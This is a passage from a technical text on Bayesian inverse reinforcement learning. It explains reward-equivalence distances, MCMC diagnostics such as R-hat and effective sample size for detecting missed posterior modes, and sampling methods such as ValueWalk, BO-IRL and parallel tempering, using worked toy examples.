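*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises another problem with EPIC. It evaluates a learned reward on transitions outside the training data, where the reward's values may be inaccurate. In a 10 × 10 grid where each move reaches a neighbouring cell or leaves the agent in place, at least 95% of randomly chosen pairs of cells are impossible transitions. The standard version of a learned reward would then depend mostly on values that no data constrained.

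Skalse and Abate's *standardised reward comparison* (STARC) distances use the transition probabilities instead. One way to compute them is as follows:

1. Pick any policy π and compute its state values V^π under the reward.
2. Replace the reward for each action by its expected value of R(s,a,S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′), which removes both shaping and redistribution.
3. Divide the result by its length, which removes scale, unless it is zero.
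4. Measure the distance between the two results.

In the loop, the policy that always stays has values of 0 in state 1 and −10 in state 2 under the shaped reward. The reward for moving from state 1 becomes 9 − 0 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0, and the reward for moving from state 2 becomes −9 + 10 + 0 = 1. The reward for staying becomes 0 in both states, so the result is the original reward.

A STARC distance is small exactly when the worst possible loss is small compared with the range of returns. The worst case covers every pair of policies where the wrong reward ranks the worse policy higher, so it includes agents that only partly optimize. The distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. This does not contradict the failure of EPIC's converse, because a STARC distance applies to one environment and one discount.

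That restriction is also STARC's main weakness. The two rewards have a STARC distance of 0 on the slippery grid but the maximum distance on the grid without slipping, where they are opposites. Their EPIC distance would be above 0 on both grids, which is too pessimistic for someone who will stay on the slippery grid but a useful warning for someone who may leave it.

Neither distance measures how much reward a wrong choice loses. In the fork task, w = 4 and w = 0.1 have a distance of 0, although a wrong turn loses 40 times as much reward under the first. The distance between w = 0.1 and w = −0.1 is the maximum, although confusing them loses at most 0.2. Such distances are good for grouping posterior samples that behave alike, but we still need the policy loss to decide which groups matter.

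Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models from different methods or data sets in this way, and expect that larger groups are more likely to be correct. This is reasonable if the models make independent errors. If they come from similar training runs, a group may be large only because its basin of attraction is large.

### Saying what an agent wants

Ramachandran and Amir distinguish learning a reward in order to act from learning it for its own sake, as in models of animals or of a poker opponent. For the second purpose they recommend the posterior mean, which minimizes the expected squared error. In the fork task the posterior mean is w = 0, which implies that the demonstrator doesn't care about hills, although the posterior nearly rules this out. A more useful answer is that the demonstrator cares strongly about hills, but the data don't determine whether it likes or dislikes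 them.

It is less clear whether two equivalent rewards describe different goals. On one view, they describe the same goal if they predict the same choices in every possible situation, and the difference between them is like the difference between measuring height from the floor and from sea level. The argument for this view is strong when the rewards differ only by shaping and scale. Such rewards rank policies identically under all transition probabilities, so the agent would make the same choices with either one.

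Skalse and Abate reach a different conclusion for people who use IRL to understand motives. They write that it is then essential for the inferred preferences to match the demonstrator's intentions, whereas for imitation the preferences only need to help the agent imitate. Their results on changed environments support this, because rewards that require the same behaviour in one environment can require opposite behaviour in another.

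The corridor example shows where the two views disagree. Either a prize of 10 for finishing or a penalty of 10/9 for every move explains why the robot goes right. Suppose the middle cell also has a side door that ends the task. A robot rewarded for finishing still goes right, but one penalised for moving leaves through the door if leaving carries no penalty, because going right would incur 10/9. To keep the two rewards equivalent, the shaping formula requires the second reward to include a penalty of 100/9 for leaving. A defender of behavioural equivalence can correctly reply that the second reward was incomplete until it assigned a number to the door, but no demonstration in the old corridor could have supplied that number. An analyst who reports "it dislikes moving" would naturally set the door's penalty to 0 and predict that the robot leaves.

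Distinguishing between goals matters in practice whenever new transitions can appear, because each description of the goal suggests a different way to extend the reward to them. If we knew all future situations and the reward for every transition in them, equivalence in those situations would be enough to predict the agent.

Passing the partition test for predictions of behaviour would still not be enough for helping the agent. An agent who plans well for R behaves identically to Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner for −R, so the reversal passes the test for any prediction of their behaviour. But a helper who gives each agent what it usually chooses would benefit the first and harm the second.

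## How to tell that a sampler has missed a mode

The draws from a chain that has never left the positive mode of the fork task look unremarkable, with a mean of 4.5, a standard deviation of 1.6 and no visible trend. To notice the missing mode, we have to compare the draws with something else, such as other chains, a known symmetry of the posterior, or a problem whose answer we already know.

### Effective sample size

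The *autocorrelation* ρ_t is the correlation between draws t steps apart in the same chain. The *effective sample size* of N draws is

N / (1 + 2Σρ_t),

where the sum runs over t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. It is the number of independent draws that would estimate the posterior mean equally well. If neighbouring draws have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step, the denominator is 19 and 1,000 draws are worth about 53.

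The program estimates the autocorrelations from the draws, so a missing mode distorts the estimate. Suppose a random walk with steps of 0.5 spends 10,000 steps in the positive mode. The effective sample size estimated from these draws is about 200. But a chain with this step size crosses between the modes once in 490,000 steps on average, so the autocorrelation over the whole posterior lasts for hundreds of thousands of steps, and the correct effective sample size for the mean of w is about 0.02.

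In *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) warn about such overestimates and estimate the effective sample size from both the autocorrelations and the differences between several chains. If the chains are stuck in different modes, this estimate is close to the number of modes they have found. In the fork task it would be about 2, however long the chains ran.

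### Comparing chains with R-hat

The *potential scale reduction factor*, written R̂ and called R-hat, measures how much several chains disagree. Run M chains of N draws each. Let W be the average variance within a chain, and let V be the variance of the M chain means, with M − 1 in the denominator. Then

R̂ = √[ (N − 1)/N + V/W ].

If all the chains have explored the same distribution, V is close to zero and R-hat is close to 1.

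If four long chains run on the fork task and two are stuck in each mode, their means are 4.49, 4.49, −4.49 and −4.49. The variance of these means is V = 4 × 4.49²/3 = 26.9, and the variance within each mode is W = 2.43, so R-hat is √(1 + 26.9/2.43), or about 3.5. For |w|, all four means are 4.49, and R-hat is about 1. If all four chains are in the same mode, R-hat is about 1 for both w and |w|.

With random starts, each chain is equally likely to end up in either mode. The test misses the problem if all four chains end up in the same one, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8. With ten chains, the probability falls to 1/512. Smaller modes are harder to find. If only 10% of starting points lead to a mode, all four chains miss it 66% of the time, and we need 29 chains for a 95% chance of finding it.

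Ten independent fork tasks have 1,024 modes. If four chains were stuck, R-hat would almost certainly reveal that something was wrong, because they would pass only if they all had the same signs for all ten weights, which has a probability of about one in a billion. But the chains would still have visited at most four modes.

Vehtari and colleagues recommend at least four chains from widely spread starting points, an R-hat below 1.01 and a total effective sample size above 400. An older rule accepted an R-hat of up to 1.1, which in a long run allows the chain means to have a standard deviation of up to 0.46 times the spread within a chain. A limit of 1.01 reduces this to 0.14 times. The stricter threshold is now common, according to *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025), which compares methods for Bayesian regression.

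Current versions of R-hat also split each chain in half and treat the halves as separate chains, which can reveal a slow drift. In the fork task, splitting lowers R-hat from 3.5 to 3.2. Vehtari and colleagues then replace the draws with their ranks, rescaled to follow a normal distribution, because ordinary R-hat fails when the variance is infinite, as it can be for heavy-tailed distributions such as the Cauchy. Ranking lowers R-hat further to 1.7, which is still far above 1.01.

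A newer version of R-hat repeats the calculation on each draw's distance from the median and takes the larger of the two values. This catches chains that have the same centre but different spreads. In one test, one chain in four had a third of the variance of the others. The older version stayed well below 1.1 in all 1,000 repetitions, while the newer one detected the problem. In *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic*, Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2022) compare the chains at different quantiles, which reveals some failures that other versions miss. They still call the diagnosis of convergence "an essentially unsolved problem".

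### What to monitor

R-hat applies to one number at a time, and the choice of number can decide the result. These are the long-run values for the fork task without splitting or ranks:

| Quantity | Two chains in each mode | All four in one mode |
|---|---|---|
| w, which is also the return of "go, then left" | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Size of w, which is also the return of the best policy | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Probability of "go" | 1.0 | 1.0 |
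| Probability of left at the fork | About 90 | 1.0 |
| Probability of "go" with the right road closed | About 18 | 1.0 |

Someone who monitored only the probability of "go" would conclude that the chains agreed, although they disagree completely about which road to take.

Raw rewards can cause the opposite problem. Suppose two chains have stayed near the original reward of the two-state loop and two near the shaped one. The reward for moving from state 2 to state 1 averages 1 in the first pair and −9 in the second. If it has a standard deviation of 2 within each chain, its R-hat is about 3.1. Yet all four chains predict the same choices, so they have converged on the behaviour though not on the reward.

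It is therefore better to monitor quantities that matter for the reward's intended use. Action probabilities are a good start, because shaping doesn't affect them. They should be computed at states the demonstrator never visited as well, since unobserved choices are a common source of separate modes. Labels such as "left is best" work less well, because stuck chains each repeat a single label, which makes the within-chain variance W zero and R-hat undefined. Even rewards that give the same action probabilities in the old environment can imply different choices in a new one.

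Computing the returns of fixed policies doesn't require planning to find the best action, and the returns show how much reward is at stake. But shaping shifts every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, so equivalent reward functions can give different returns. Taking the difference between two policies' returns from the same state removes this shift. The result still depends on which policies we choose. For example, a policy that goes and then tosses a coin at the fork has an average return of 0 for every w, so its return can't reveal the two modes.

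Comparing the choices that each chain's rewards imply in planned new environments can reveal differences that the other checks miss. For example, the four chains in the loop would imply different choices in state 2 if moving from there failed half the time and each action kept its inferred reward. This check requires planning for every posterior draw and covers only the environments that someone thought of.

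Katupilla and Lakshminath tested a parallel sampler whose failure was visible in one measure but not in another. Its score for sorting trajectories by expert fell from 0.905 with two parallel processes to 0.035, close to chance, with 16. The average error in the recovered reward weights stayed between 1.15 and 1.37. They traced the failure to the step that merged the results, which often counted one group as several.

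### What published work has checked

*Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* introduced the Bayesian REX method and judged how well the sampler mixed by looking at plots of three of the 65 weights. If five weights were stuck, three randomly chosen plots would include none of them 78% of the time.

The paper also compared posterior returns with real game scores. For four policies of increasing skill in the Atari game Breakout, the posterior mean returns were 0.8, 7.4, 12.4 and 21.5, and the average scores were 2.2, 16.6, 26.7 and 43.8, so the posterior means put these policies in the right order. But a policy that never released the ball had a posterior mean return of 6,256 and a score of 0. Comparing returns with real scores tests the sampler, the model and the data together, so we can't conclude from this error that the chain failed. A perfect sampler would produce the same error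 if the reward features were poor.

In their 2024 paper on ValueWalk, Bajgar and colleagues reported an R-hat of at most 1.01 for each of the nine rewards in their 3 × 3 grid, using 1,000 draws after 100 warm-up steps. Their evidence that the draws matched PolicyWalk's was a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for differences between two distributions. All nine p-values were above 0.2.

Agreement between two samplers that move in different ways is stronger evidence than R-hat alone that no mode was missed. But comparing them one reward at a time can miss differences in how the rewards combine. For example, peaks at (4, −4) and (−4, 4) give each reward the same distribution as peaks at (4, 4) and (−4, −4). The grid was also an easy case because each state had its own reward, so the likelihood had no barriers. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) used ValueWalk draws as the reference for judging a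 variational method. Such a comparison is only as reliable as the reference, since both methods could miss the same mode.

Two 2025 studies of active learning describe their sampling by run length, step-size tuning and thinning. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* collected 200 draws per run. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* collected 200, 500 or 1,000, depending on the environment, and kept every other one. Even 200 independent draws would provide only half the effective sample size that Vehtari and colleagues recommend. Thinning reduces the correlation between the remaining draws but can't recover a mode that the sampler missed.

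Both studies started a new chain after each demonstration, which allows another check that takes little extra work. We can weight the old draws by the likelihood of the new demonstration and compare them with the new draws. If the two sets differ by more than random error, at least one run probably missed part of the posterior.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, relied partly on a theoretical argument. In their model, each agent values its own reward plus the other agents' rewards multiplied by its level of altruism. They sampled with a Langevin method, which follows the slope of the log posterior and adds random noise. They argued that a Gaussian prior makes the posterior strongly concave, so that the sampler converges quickly, but they gave no formal proof.

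The fork task shows that a Gaussian prior isn't enough in general. Even with a soft-optimal demonstrator, the prior's standard deviation would have to drop from 3 to below about 0.39 to remove the valley at w = 0 after 20 choices of "go". Villin and Dimitrakakis used narrow priors for the reward parameters, with standard deviations of 1/40 and 1/6, so their claim could hold for those parameters. But they used a uniform prior for the altruism levels, which adds no concavity. They also point out that one of their posteriors resembles a mixture of log-concave distributions, but such a mixture can have two modes, as it does when its components are two distant Gaussians.

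Their experiments give better evidence. In random games with known rewards, their best method had an average altruism error of 0.024 over ten runs, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. If an equally probable mode had implied very different levels of altruism, a chain that settled at random would have ended up in that mode in about half the runs, and the average error would have been much larger. The experiments can't rule out modes that the sampler rarely reaches.

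### Stronger tests

The simplest improvement is to spread the starting points deliberately. In the fork task, starting two chains at w = 5 and two at w = −5 would always reveal both modes. When we don't know where the modes are, we can start many chains at random and count how often they end up in the same place. If there were 1,024 modes, all equally easy to reach, 100 chains would end up in about 95 of them. A low number of repeats would therefore suggest that most modes remained unvisited.

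Runs need different starting points even when their other settings differ. Katupilla and Lakshminath's short runs gave the same poor grouping score at three proposal widths, but they all used one random seed, so their agreement is weak evidence that the result was correct.

A known symmetry lets us test even a single chain. After 20 choices of "go", changing the sign of w leaves the posterior density the same. We can take a draw, such as w = 3.83, reverse its sign and check whether the chain ever comes near −3.83. A chain that has mixed well should spend half its time on each side of zero, and one that never visits the negative side has missed a mode. The same test works for swapping the labels of two experts, or for reversing both the reward and the planner.

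If the symmetry is only approximate, we have to compare the densities. After the demonstrator turns left once, the density at −3.83 is about 1/2,100 of the density at 3.83, so a few hundred draws without a negative value are no cause for concern. Some failures are harmless even when the symmetry is exact, such as never visiting a reordered copy of the same neural network. This test finds only modes related by a symmetry we already know about.

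*Simulation-based calibration* tests the sampler on artificial data:

1. Draw a reward from the prior.
2. Simulate demonstrations from that reward.
3. Run the sampler on the demonstrations, without using the true reward.
4. Record the rank of the true value among the posterior draws.
5. Repeat many times and check that every rank is equally common.

The ranks should be uniform because, given the simulated data, the true value is also a draw from the posterior. With 99 independent posterior draws, each of the 100 possible ranks should occur 1% of the time. In the fork task, a sampler that settles in a random mode misses the one containing the true w half the time. If the modes are well separated, the true w in those cases lies above or below every draw, so the highest and lowest ranks each occur about 25% of the time.

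Calibration also depends on the monitored quantity, since the ranks of |w| would look correct even if the sampler missed a mode. Starting every chain at the true reward is convenient but can also ruin the test. Each chain then explores the correct mode, and the ranks of w are uniform even though the sampler never finds the other one.

A simpler version of the test is to check how often the sampler's intervals contain the true value. If a sampler finds only one of two equal, widely separated modes, its 90% intervals will contain the true value about 45% of the time. ValueWalk's coverage of 88.8% on the 100 random grids is good evidence that it wasn't often missing a mode of that kind, but it could easily have missed smaller ones. If a missing mode has 1% of the probability, we would expect the true reward to be in it only once in 100 simulations.

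Calibration takes hundreds of complete runs, which may require too much computation when each step involves planning. It also averages over data sets that are likely under the prior, so the sampler can do well on average and still fail on the real demonstrations. And because the simulated demonstrator follows the model exactly, a good result doesn't show whether the model describes a real person.

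For a small problem, we can compute the posterior on a grid and compare the sampler with the exact answer. In the fork task, 2,001 values of w between −10 and 10 are enough to show that each mode has half the probability, or that the negative mode has 0.2% after a left turn. With 100 values per weight, two weights require 10,000 calculations and ten require 10²⁰. The grid is therefore most useful on a reduced version of the real problem, although the full problem may have modes that the reduced one lacks.

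### Modes that no sample can rule out

Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that their version of R-hat "can be defeated too". The same is true of every test that uses only a sampler's output. A sampler calculates the posterior density, and sometimes its slope, at a finite number of points. We can construct another posterior that has the same unnormalized density and slope at all those points but has an extra narrow peak elsewhere. With the same starting points and random numbers, the sampler would produce the same draws for both posteriors. Any test based on those draws would therefore give the same result, even if the extra peak held 99% of the probability.

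Suppose, for example, that four chains on the fork task stay in the positive mode and never propose a negative value. They would produce the same draws if the prior ruled out negative values. The chains would then have found the whole posterior, but under the original prior they would have missed half of it.

To rule out another mode, we need information about the posterior between and beyond the sampled points, which a proof of concavity provides. For example, the log posterior is strictly concave with Bradley-Terry preferences, a known α, a reward that is linear in its features, and a Gaussian prior on unrestricted weights. It can then have only one peak, but we still need to check whether the chains have travelled the full length of any ridge.

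## Methods for reaching all the modes

The best way to reach a missing mode depends on what the analyst knows. An analyst who knows which rewards are equivalent can keep one from each class or make the sampler jump between equivalent rewards. If the locations of the modes are unknown, the analyst has to search for them or collect data that rule some of them out.

### Keeping one reward from each class

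*Gauge fixing* replaces every equivalence class by a single representative, so the sampler no longer has a ridge to explore. In the two-state loop, we can follow the economists' rule and set the reward for staying in either state to zero. Shaping with Φ(1) = 10r₁₁ and Φ(2) = 10r₂₂ puts any reward into this form and leaves two unknowns instead of four:

r₁₂′ = r₁₂ − 10r₁₁ + 9r₂₂,  r₂₁′ = r₂₁ + 9r₁₁ − 10r₂₂.

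The original and shaped rewards from the earlier table both become r₁₂′ = 0 and r₂₁′ = 1. The conversion takes almost no computation.

Reducing the four rewards to two also changes the prior. If the four rewards have independent Gaussian priors with standard deviation 10, the formulas above give each of the two remaining rewards a standard deviation of 135, and their correlation is −0.99. Giving these two rewards independent Gaussian priors with standard deviation 10 instead would change what the prior implies about behaviour. The gap g₁ between moving and staying in state 1 would have a standard deviation of 7.1 instead of 12.3.

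The choice of representative can also favour some states over others. According to Singh and colleagues, the usual approach in related choice models sets the last value to zero and puts a prior on the rest. If the other values have independent priors with standard deviation σ, the difference in value between the last state and any other has standard deviation σ, while the difference between any two of the other states has standard deviation 1.41σ. The prior then depends on which state comes last. Forcing the values to sum to zero, as Singh and colleagues did, can treat all states alike.

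When we remove scale, we also need a *volume factor*. Suppose the reward has two weights, a and b, with independent Gaussian priors centered at zero with standard deviations 3 and 1. The demonstrator is optimal, so only the direction of (a, b) matters, and we keep the rewards of length 1. The prior density at (0, 1) is 0.64 times the density at (1, 0). But each direction stands for a ray of rewards, and a thin wedge around the ray widens in proportion to the distance r from zero. If we multiply the prior by r and integrate along each ray, the direction of b is 0.11 times as probable as the direction of a. Without the factor r, the result would be 0.33. With d weights the factor is r^(d−1), so the error from leaving it out grows quickly with d. Removing shaping doesn't cause this problem because the formulas are linear, so the volume factor is a constant that cancels.

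### Two regions that met only at zero

Fixing the length of the reward can also create separate regions. The fork task has one weight, so the only rewards of length 1 are w = 1 and w = −1. A chain on the full line could pass through zero, if only rarely, but fixing the length removes every point between the two.

With more weights, the rewards of length 1 form a connected circle or sphere, but the subset that fits the data may be disconnected. Suppose stopping gives an unknown reward v that cannot be negative, and an optimal demonstrator goes instead of stopping. Then |w| must be at least v. In the plane of w and v, the compatible rewards form two wedges that touch only at zero. On the circle, these wedges become two arcs separated by a 90-degree gap, which a sampler with small steps can't cross.

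Fixing the length of w is also wrong for a Boltzmann demonstrator with known α, because the size of the reward affects the demonstrator's choices. With α = 1 and |w| = 1, the demonstrator would go only 73% of the time, a poor fit to data in which it went all 20 times. The analyst would have to let α vary instead.

### BO-IRL: searching with one point per class

In *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*, Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) use the equivalences to speed up a search for rewards under which the demonstrations have a high likelihood. Computing each likelihood requires planning, so their method, BO-IRL, fits a *Gaussian process* (a smooth estimate with error bars) to the values computed so far. It then evaluates the reward with the largest expected improvement and updates the fit.

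A Gaussian process needs a measure of how similar two rewards are. The usual measures depend on the distance between their parameters, but equivalent rewards can be far apart. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore project each reward to a new point before measuring distances:

1. Take a demonstrated trajectory τ.
2. Sample other trajectories τ′ uniformly, with the same starting state and length.
3. Compute ρ(R) = exp(R(τ)) / [exp(R(τ)) + Σ exp(R(τ′))], where R(τ) is the discounted total reward.
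4. Repeat for every demonstration and use the list of results as the reward's coordinates.

Shaping adds γ^L Φ(s_L) − Φ(s₀) to the total reward of a trajectory with L steps. The starting state s₀ is the same for all trajectories, so its term cancels. The last state s_L may differ, but γ^L shrinks its term as L grows. With Φ(2) = 10 in the loop, this term can change a total by 3.5 after 10 steps and by 0.05 after 50. The projection therefore maps shaped rewards to almost the same point when trajectories are long, and to exactly the same point when they all end in the same state.

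The projection merges reward functions only if they give trajectories the same probabilities. Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that it merges every kind of equivalent reward, provided that the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(R(τ)). But it doesn't merge rewards that differ only in scale, even though they have the same optimal policies. If τ has a reward of 1 and its only alternative has a reward of 0, ρ is 0.73, and doubling the rewards raises it to 0.88.

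The experiments counted how often each method matched the expert's average return, and how many iterations it needed:

| Method | Coin-collecting grid | Road network | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| BO-IRL with projection | 70%, 16 iterations | 100%, 2 | 80%, 51 |
| BO-IRL with an ordinary Gaussian kernel | 50%, 30 | 80%, 9.5 | 20%, 28 |
| Ramachandran and Amir's method | 80%, 631 | 80%, 98 | No result |

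The projection clearly helped, although the number of iterations varied a lot between runs. In the maze, the ordinary kernel needed fewer iterations when it succeeded, but it succeeded in only 20% of runs.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also plotted the posteriors from Ramachandran and Amir's method, with a uniform prior, for the grid and the road network. The posteriors were concentrated near the true reward and missed other regions that fitted equally well. BO-IRL found several of these regions. In the road network they formed straight bands, because any reward with the right trade-off between travel time and left turns explains the routes. The plots are direct evidence that a reward sampler missed part of its target. However, a band is a ridge, so the chain may have been moving along it slowly rather than stuck behind a barrier.

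On a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, the regions were disjoint. The unknowns in the reward were a penalty and the distance within which the arm counts as having arrived. The success rate fell in later iterations even as the likelihood improved. By iteration 90, the search had moved to a reward with a large distance. This reward fitted the demonstrations better than the small-distance reward from iteration 11, but it rewarded the arm for stopping well short of the target. Finding more modes can therefore make behaviour worse if the analyst acts on the one with the highest likelihood.

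BO-IRL maps the likelihood and does not sample from the posterior, so it doesn't measure how probable each region is. It can still supply starting points for Markov chains. The experiments used rewards with very few parameters, and Balakrishnan and colleagues leave rewards with more parameters to future work.

### Jumping along a known symmetry

After 20 observed choices of "go", the fork task's posterior density is the same at w and −w, so the chain always accepts a proposal to reverse the sign of w. If one proposal in ten is a reversal, the chain changes modes every ten steps on average, compared with once in 19 million steps for a random walk with steps of 0.1. The chain still needs its ordinary small steps, because reversals alone would visit only two points.

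A proposal that applies a fixed transformation T is valid if applying T twice returns to the starting point and the chain accepts with probability

min{ 1, P(T(R) | D) × |det T′(R)| / P(R | D) },

where P now stands for the posterior density and |det T′(R)| is the factor by which T changes volumes. For a change of sign this factor is 1. Doubling all the rewards is not valid by itself, because doubling twice doesn't undo it. The program can instead choose between doubling and halving with equal probability. With ten rewards, the factor is then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for doubling and 1/1,024 for halving. Without it, the chain would sample from the wrong distribution.

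The symmetry doesn't have to be exact. If the prior on w has mean 1 instead of 0, the chain accepts a move from 3.83 to −3.83 with probability 0.43. If we saw the demonstrator turn left once, the chain accepts about one reversal in 500 from the positive mode and every reversal back, so it still spends the correct 0.2% of its time on the negative side.

Other symmetries can be used in the same way. Swapping two experts' rewards crosses the barrier that label switching creates, and reversing the signs of both α and the reward crosses the barrier between a good planner and a reversed one. With ten fork tasks, reversing one randomly chosen weight at a time is enough to reach all 1,024 modes. Singh and colleagues used a continuous version, the extra shift and rescaling described earlier, to move along ridges. They drew the new shift and scale from a density that includes the volume factor.

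If a search has found two modes that no symmetry connects, the sampler can propose jumps equal to the distance between them. After one left turn, the peaks of the fork task are at 3.83 and −2.09, so the sampler can propose adding or subtracting 5.92, each with probability one half. This works well when the modes have similar shapes. When they don't, most jumps land in regions of low density, and this gets worse with each additional weight. None of these moves can find a mode that the analyst doesn't know about.

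### ValueWalk: sampling values instead of rewards

A change of coordinates can make each step much cheaper. ValueWalk, the sampler by Bajgar and colleagues, avoids planning by moving through the space of action values:

1. Propose a value Q(s,a) for every state and action.
2. Compute the reward R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[max_b Q(s′,b)].
3. Compute the prior density of this reward and multiply it by det(I − γP_Q).
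4. Multiply by the Boltzmann likelihood, which depends directly on Q.
5. Accept or reject Q and R together.

In step 3, I is the identity matrix and P_Q contains the probabilities of going from each state-action pair to the next if the agent then takes the action with the highest Q-value. The determinant is the volume factor for the change from rewards to values. When the reward depends only on the state, ValueWalk samples one value per state instead.

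In the two-state loop, with one reward for each state and action, the determinant is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 when moving is always best and (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 when staying is always best. Leaving it out would multiply the weight of the second group of rewards by 19 relative to the first. Bajgar and colleagues found that in practice their samples hardly changed without the determinant. This is probably because it changes only when the optimal policy changes, so it cancels if nearly all the plausible rewards have the same optimal policy. But separate modes often have different optimal policies, so leaving out the determinant could give them the wrong probabilities. Bajgar and colleagues' algorithm for continuous states doesn't include it.

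ValueWalk's largest advantage is speed. These are the seconds per effective sample on three grids:

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |

In an environment with 144 states, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo made PolicyWalk 13 times faster, and sampling values instead of rewards made it another 24 times faster. On control tasks with continuous states, such as landing a simulated spacecraft, ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes.

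Faster steps don't remove a barrier between modes. ValueWalk was 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk at 144 states, and log 320 is 5.8, so the same speed-up would compensate for a barrier of 5.8 nats. In the fork task, eight or nine more observed choices of "go" would cancel that speed-up. Working with values doesn't simplify the fork task's posterior either. The values of left and right are w and −w, so the sampler still has one unknown and a barrier of 12.6 nats.

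When every state and action has its own reward, changing coordinates to Q improves the shape of the likelihood, because the log likelihood is concave in Q. But in this case the likelihood has no barriers even in the original coordinates. Bajgar and colleagues did not test a posterior known to have separate modes.

### Tempering: flattening the posterior

If we don't know where the modes are, we can lower the barriers between them. *Parallel tempering* runs several chains at once, each with its own temperature T. The chain at temperature T samples from the posterior density raised to the power β = 1/T, which divides every difference in log density by T. In the fork task, the barrier is 12.6 nats at T = 1 but only 1 nat at T = 12.6, which a chain can cross easily.

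The version that Woodard, Schmidler and Huber (2009) analyse in *Conditions for rapid mixing of parallel and simulated tempering on multimodal distributions* works as follows:

1. Choose temperatures from T = 1 upwards, usually each a fixed multiple of the one before, such as 1, 2.3, 5.4 and 12.6.
2. Update the chains with ordinary Metropolis steps, each at its own temperature.
3. Pick two neighbouring temperatures and propose that their chains exchange their current rewards.
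4. Accept the exchange with probability min{1, exp[(β_cold − β_hot)(log p(R_hot) − log p(R_cold))]}, where p is the original posterior density.
5. Repeat, and keep only the draws at T = 1.

Suppose the chain at T = 1 is at w = 3.83 and the one at T = 2 is at w = −3. The log density is 0.23 lower at −3, so the chains swap positions with probability exp(−0.5 × 0.23), or 89%. If they swap, the cold chain changes modes without crossing the valley. If the hot chain were at −1, nearer the bottom of the valley, the probability would be only 8%.

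The program uses only ratios of posterior densities, so it doesn't need P(D). Four temperatures require four times as much planning per round as one, and more unknowns usually require more temperatures, since neighbouring distributions must overlap for exchanges to succeed. The hot chains also need larger steps because their distributions are wider. At T = 12.6, the fork task's distribution has a standard deviation of about 11.

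We can also raise only the likelihood to the power β. Twenty observed choices of "go" then count as 1.6 at T = 12.6, and the barrier is 0.7 nats. This helps with ridges because it makes them wider but not longer. Tempering the prior as well would also lengthen them, so a random walk would need about as many steps as before.

*Tempered sequential Monte Carlo* applies the same idea to a population of particles. It starts with draws from the prior, where β = 0, and raises β to 1 in small steps. At each step it weights the particles by the likelihood raised to the power of the increase in β, then resamples and moves them as in ordinary sequential Monte Carlo. The particles can cross between modes while β is small. In the fork task, one intermediate step at β = 0.5 keeps the effective sample size above about half the number of particles.

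This method uses every observation from the start, so it avoids the data-order problem described earlier. Repeated resampling can still delete a mode by chance, and a mode that occupies a tiny part of the prior may get no particles. If one prior draw in a million lands in that mode, there is a 99.9% chance that 1,000 particles will all miss it.

### When tempering stays slow

Woodard and colleagues divide the space of unknowns into regions with one mode each. They give four conditions for fast mixing, where the time grows as a power of the problem's size rather than exponentially. Each chain must mix well within a region, and the hottest chain must move easily between regions. The distributions at neighbouring temperatures must overlap, and no region may lose too much of its probability as the temperature rises.

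They proved that these conditions hold for a mixture of two Gaussians of equal width in M dimensions, where an ordinary random walk is exponentially slow. With equal weights, M + 1 temperatures are enough. But their bound on the convergence rate includes a factor of 1/8,388,608 for two modes and four temperatures, even if all the conditions hold perfectly. The bound therefore shows how convergence time grows, but it is little help in deciding how long a particular run should be.

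The fourth condition fails when modes differ in width. Suppose two Gaussian modes each hold half the posterior probability, and one is half as wide as the other in each of 20 directions. The narrow mode must then be about a million times as high. Flattening reduces this difference in height, but the narrow mode still has much less volume. At temperature T, the narrow mode's probability is 2^(−20(1 − 1/T)) times the wide mode's, which is about 1/1,000 at T = 2 and 1/260,000 at T = 10. The hot chains can cross between modes but almost never reach the narrow one, and the cold chains can't cross to it.

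Woodard, Schmidler and Huber (2009), in *Sufficient Conditions for Torpid Mixing of Parallel and Simulated Tempering*, measure this effect by the *persistence* of a region, which is its probability at the higher temperature divided by its probability at T = 1, capped at 1. They prove that low persistence can make tempering exponentially slow. Woodard's thesis, *Conditions for Rapid and Torpid Mixing of Parallel and Simulated Tempering* (2007), gives Gaussians of unequal widths as an example and notes that no choice of temperatures, however many, helps.

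The sampler can miss half the posterior and still pass the usual checks, with chains exchanging rewards often and the hottest chain mixing quickly. Reward posteriors could easily have modes like these, for instance if one explanation requires precise values for 20 weights and another allows almost any values for them.

Newer proofs extend the fast-convergence results to more cases. *Polynomial Mixing Times of Simulated Tempering for Mixture Targets by Conductance Decomposition* (2025) studies simulated tempering, in which a single chain changes its own temperature. It points out that the 2009 example fixed the positions of the two Gaussians in each coordinate, which left open how the mixing time depends on the distance between modes. *Rapid convergence of tempering chains to multimodal Gibbs measures* (2026) considers densities of the form exp(−U/T) as T falls towards zero. Every barrier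 then grows in proportion to 1/T, much as the fork task's barrier grows with the number of observations. Even so, the convergence rate of tempering falls only as a power of T. This is compatible with the slow examples, which become exponentially slow as the number of unknowns grows.

### Stacking chains that never mixed

Instead of making the chains mix, we can combine them afterwards. Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2020), in *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations*, propose the following procedure:

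1. Run many chains from widely spread starting points, and check that each has mixed within its own region.
2. If there are many chains, group those that agree according to R-hat.
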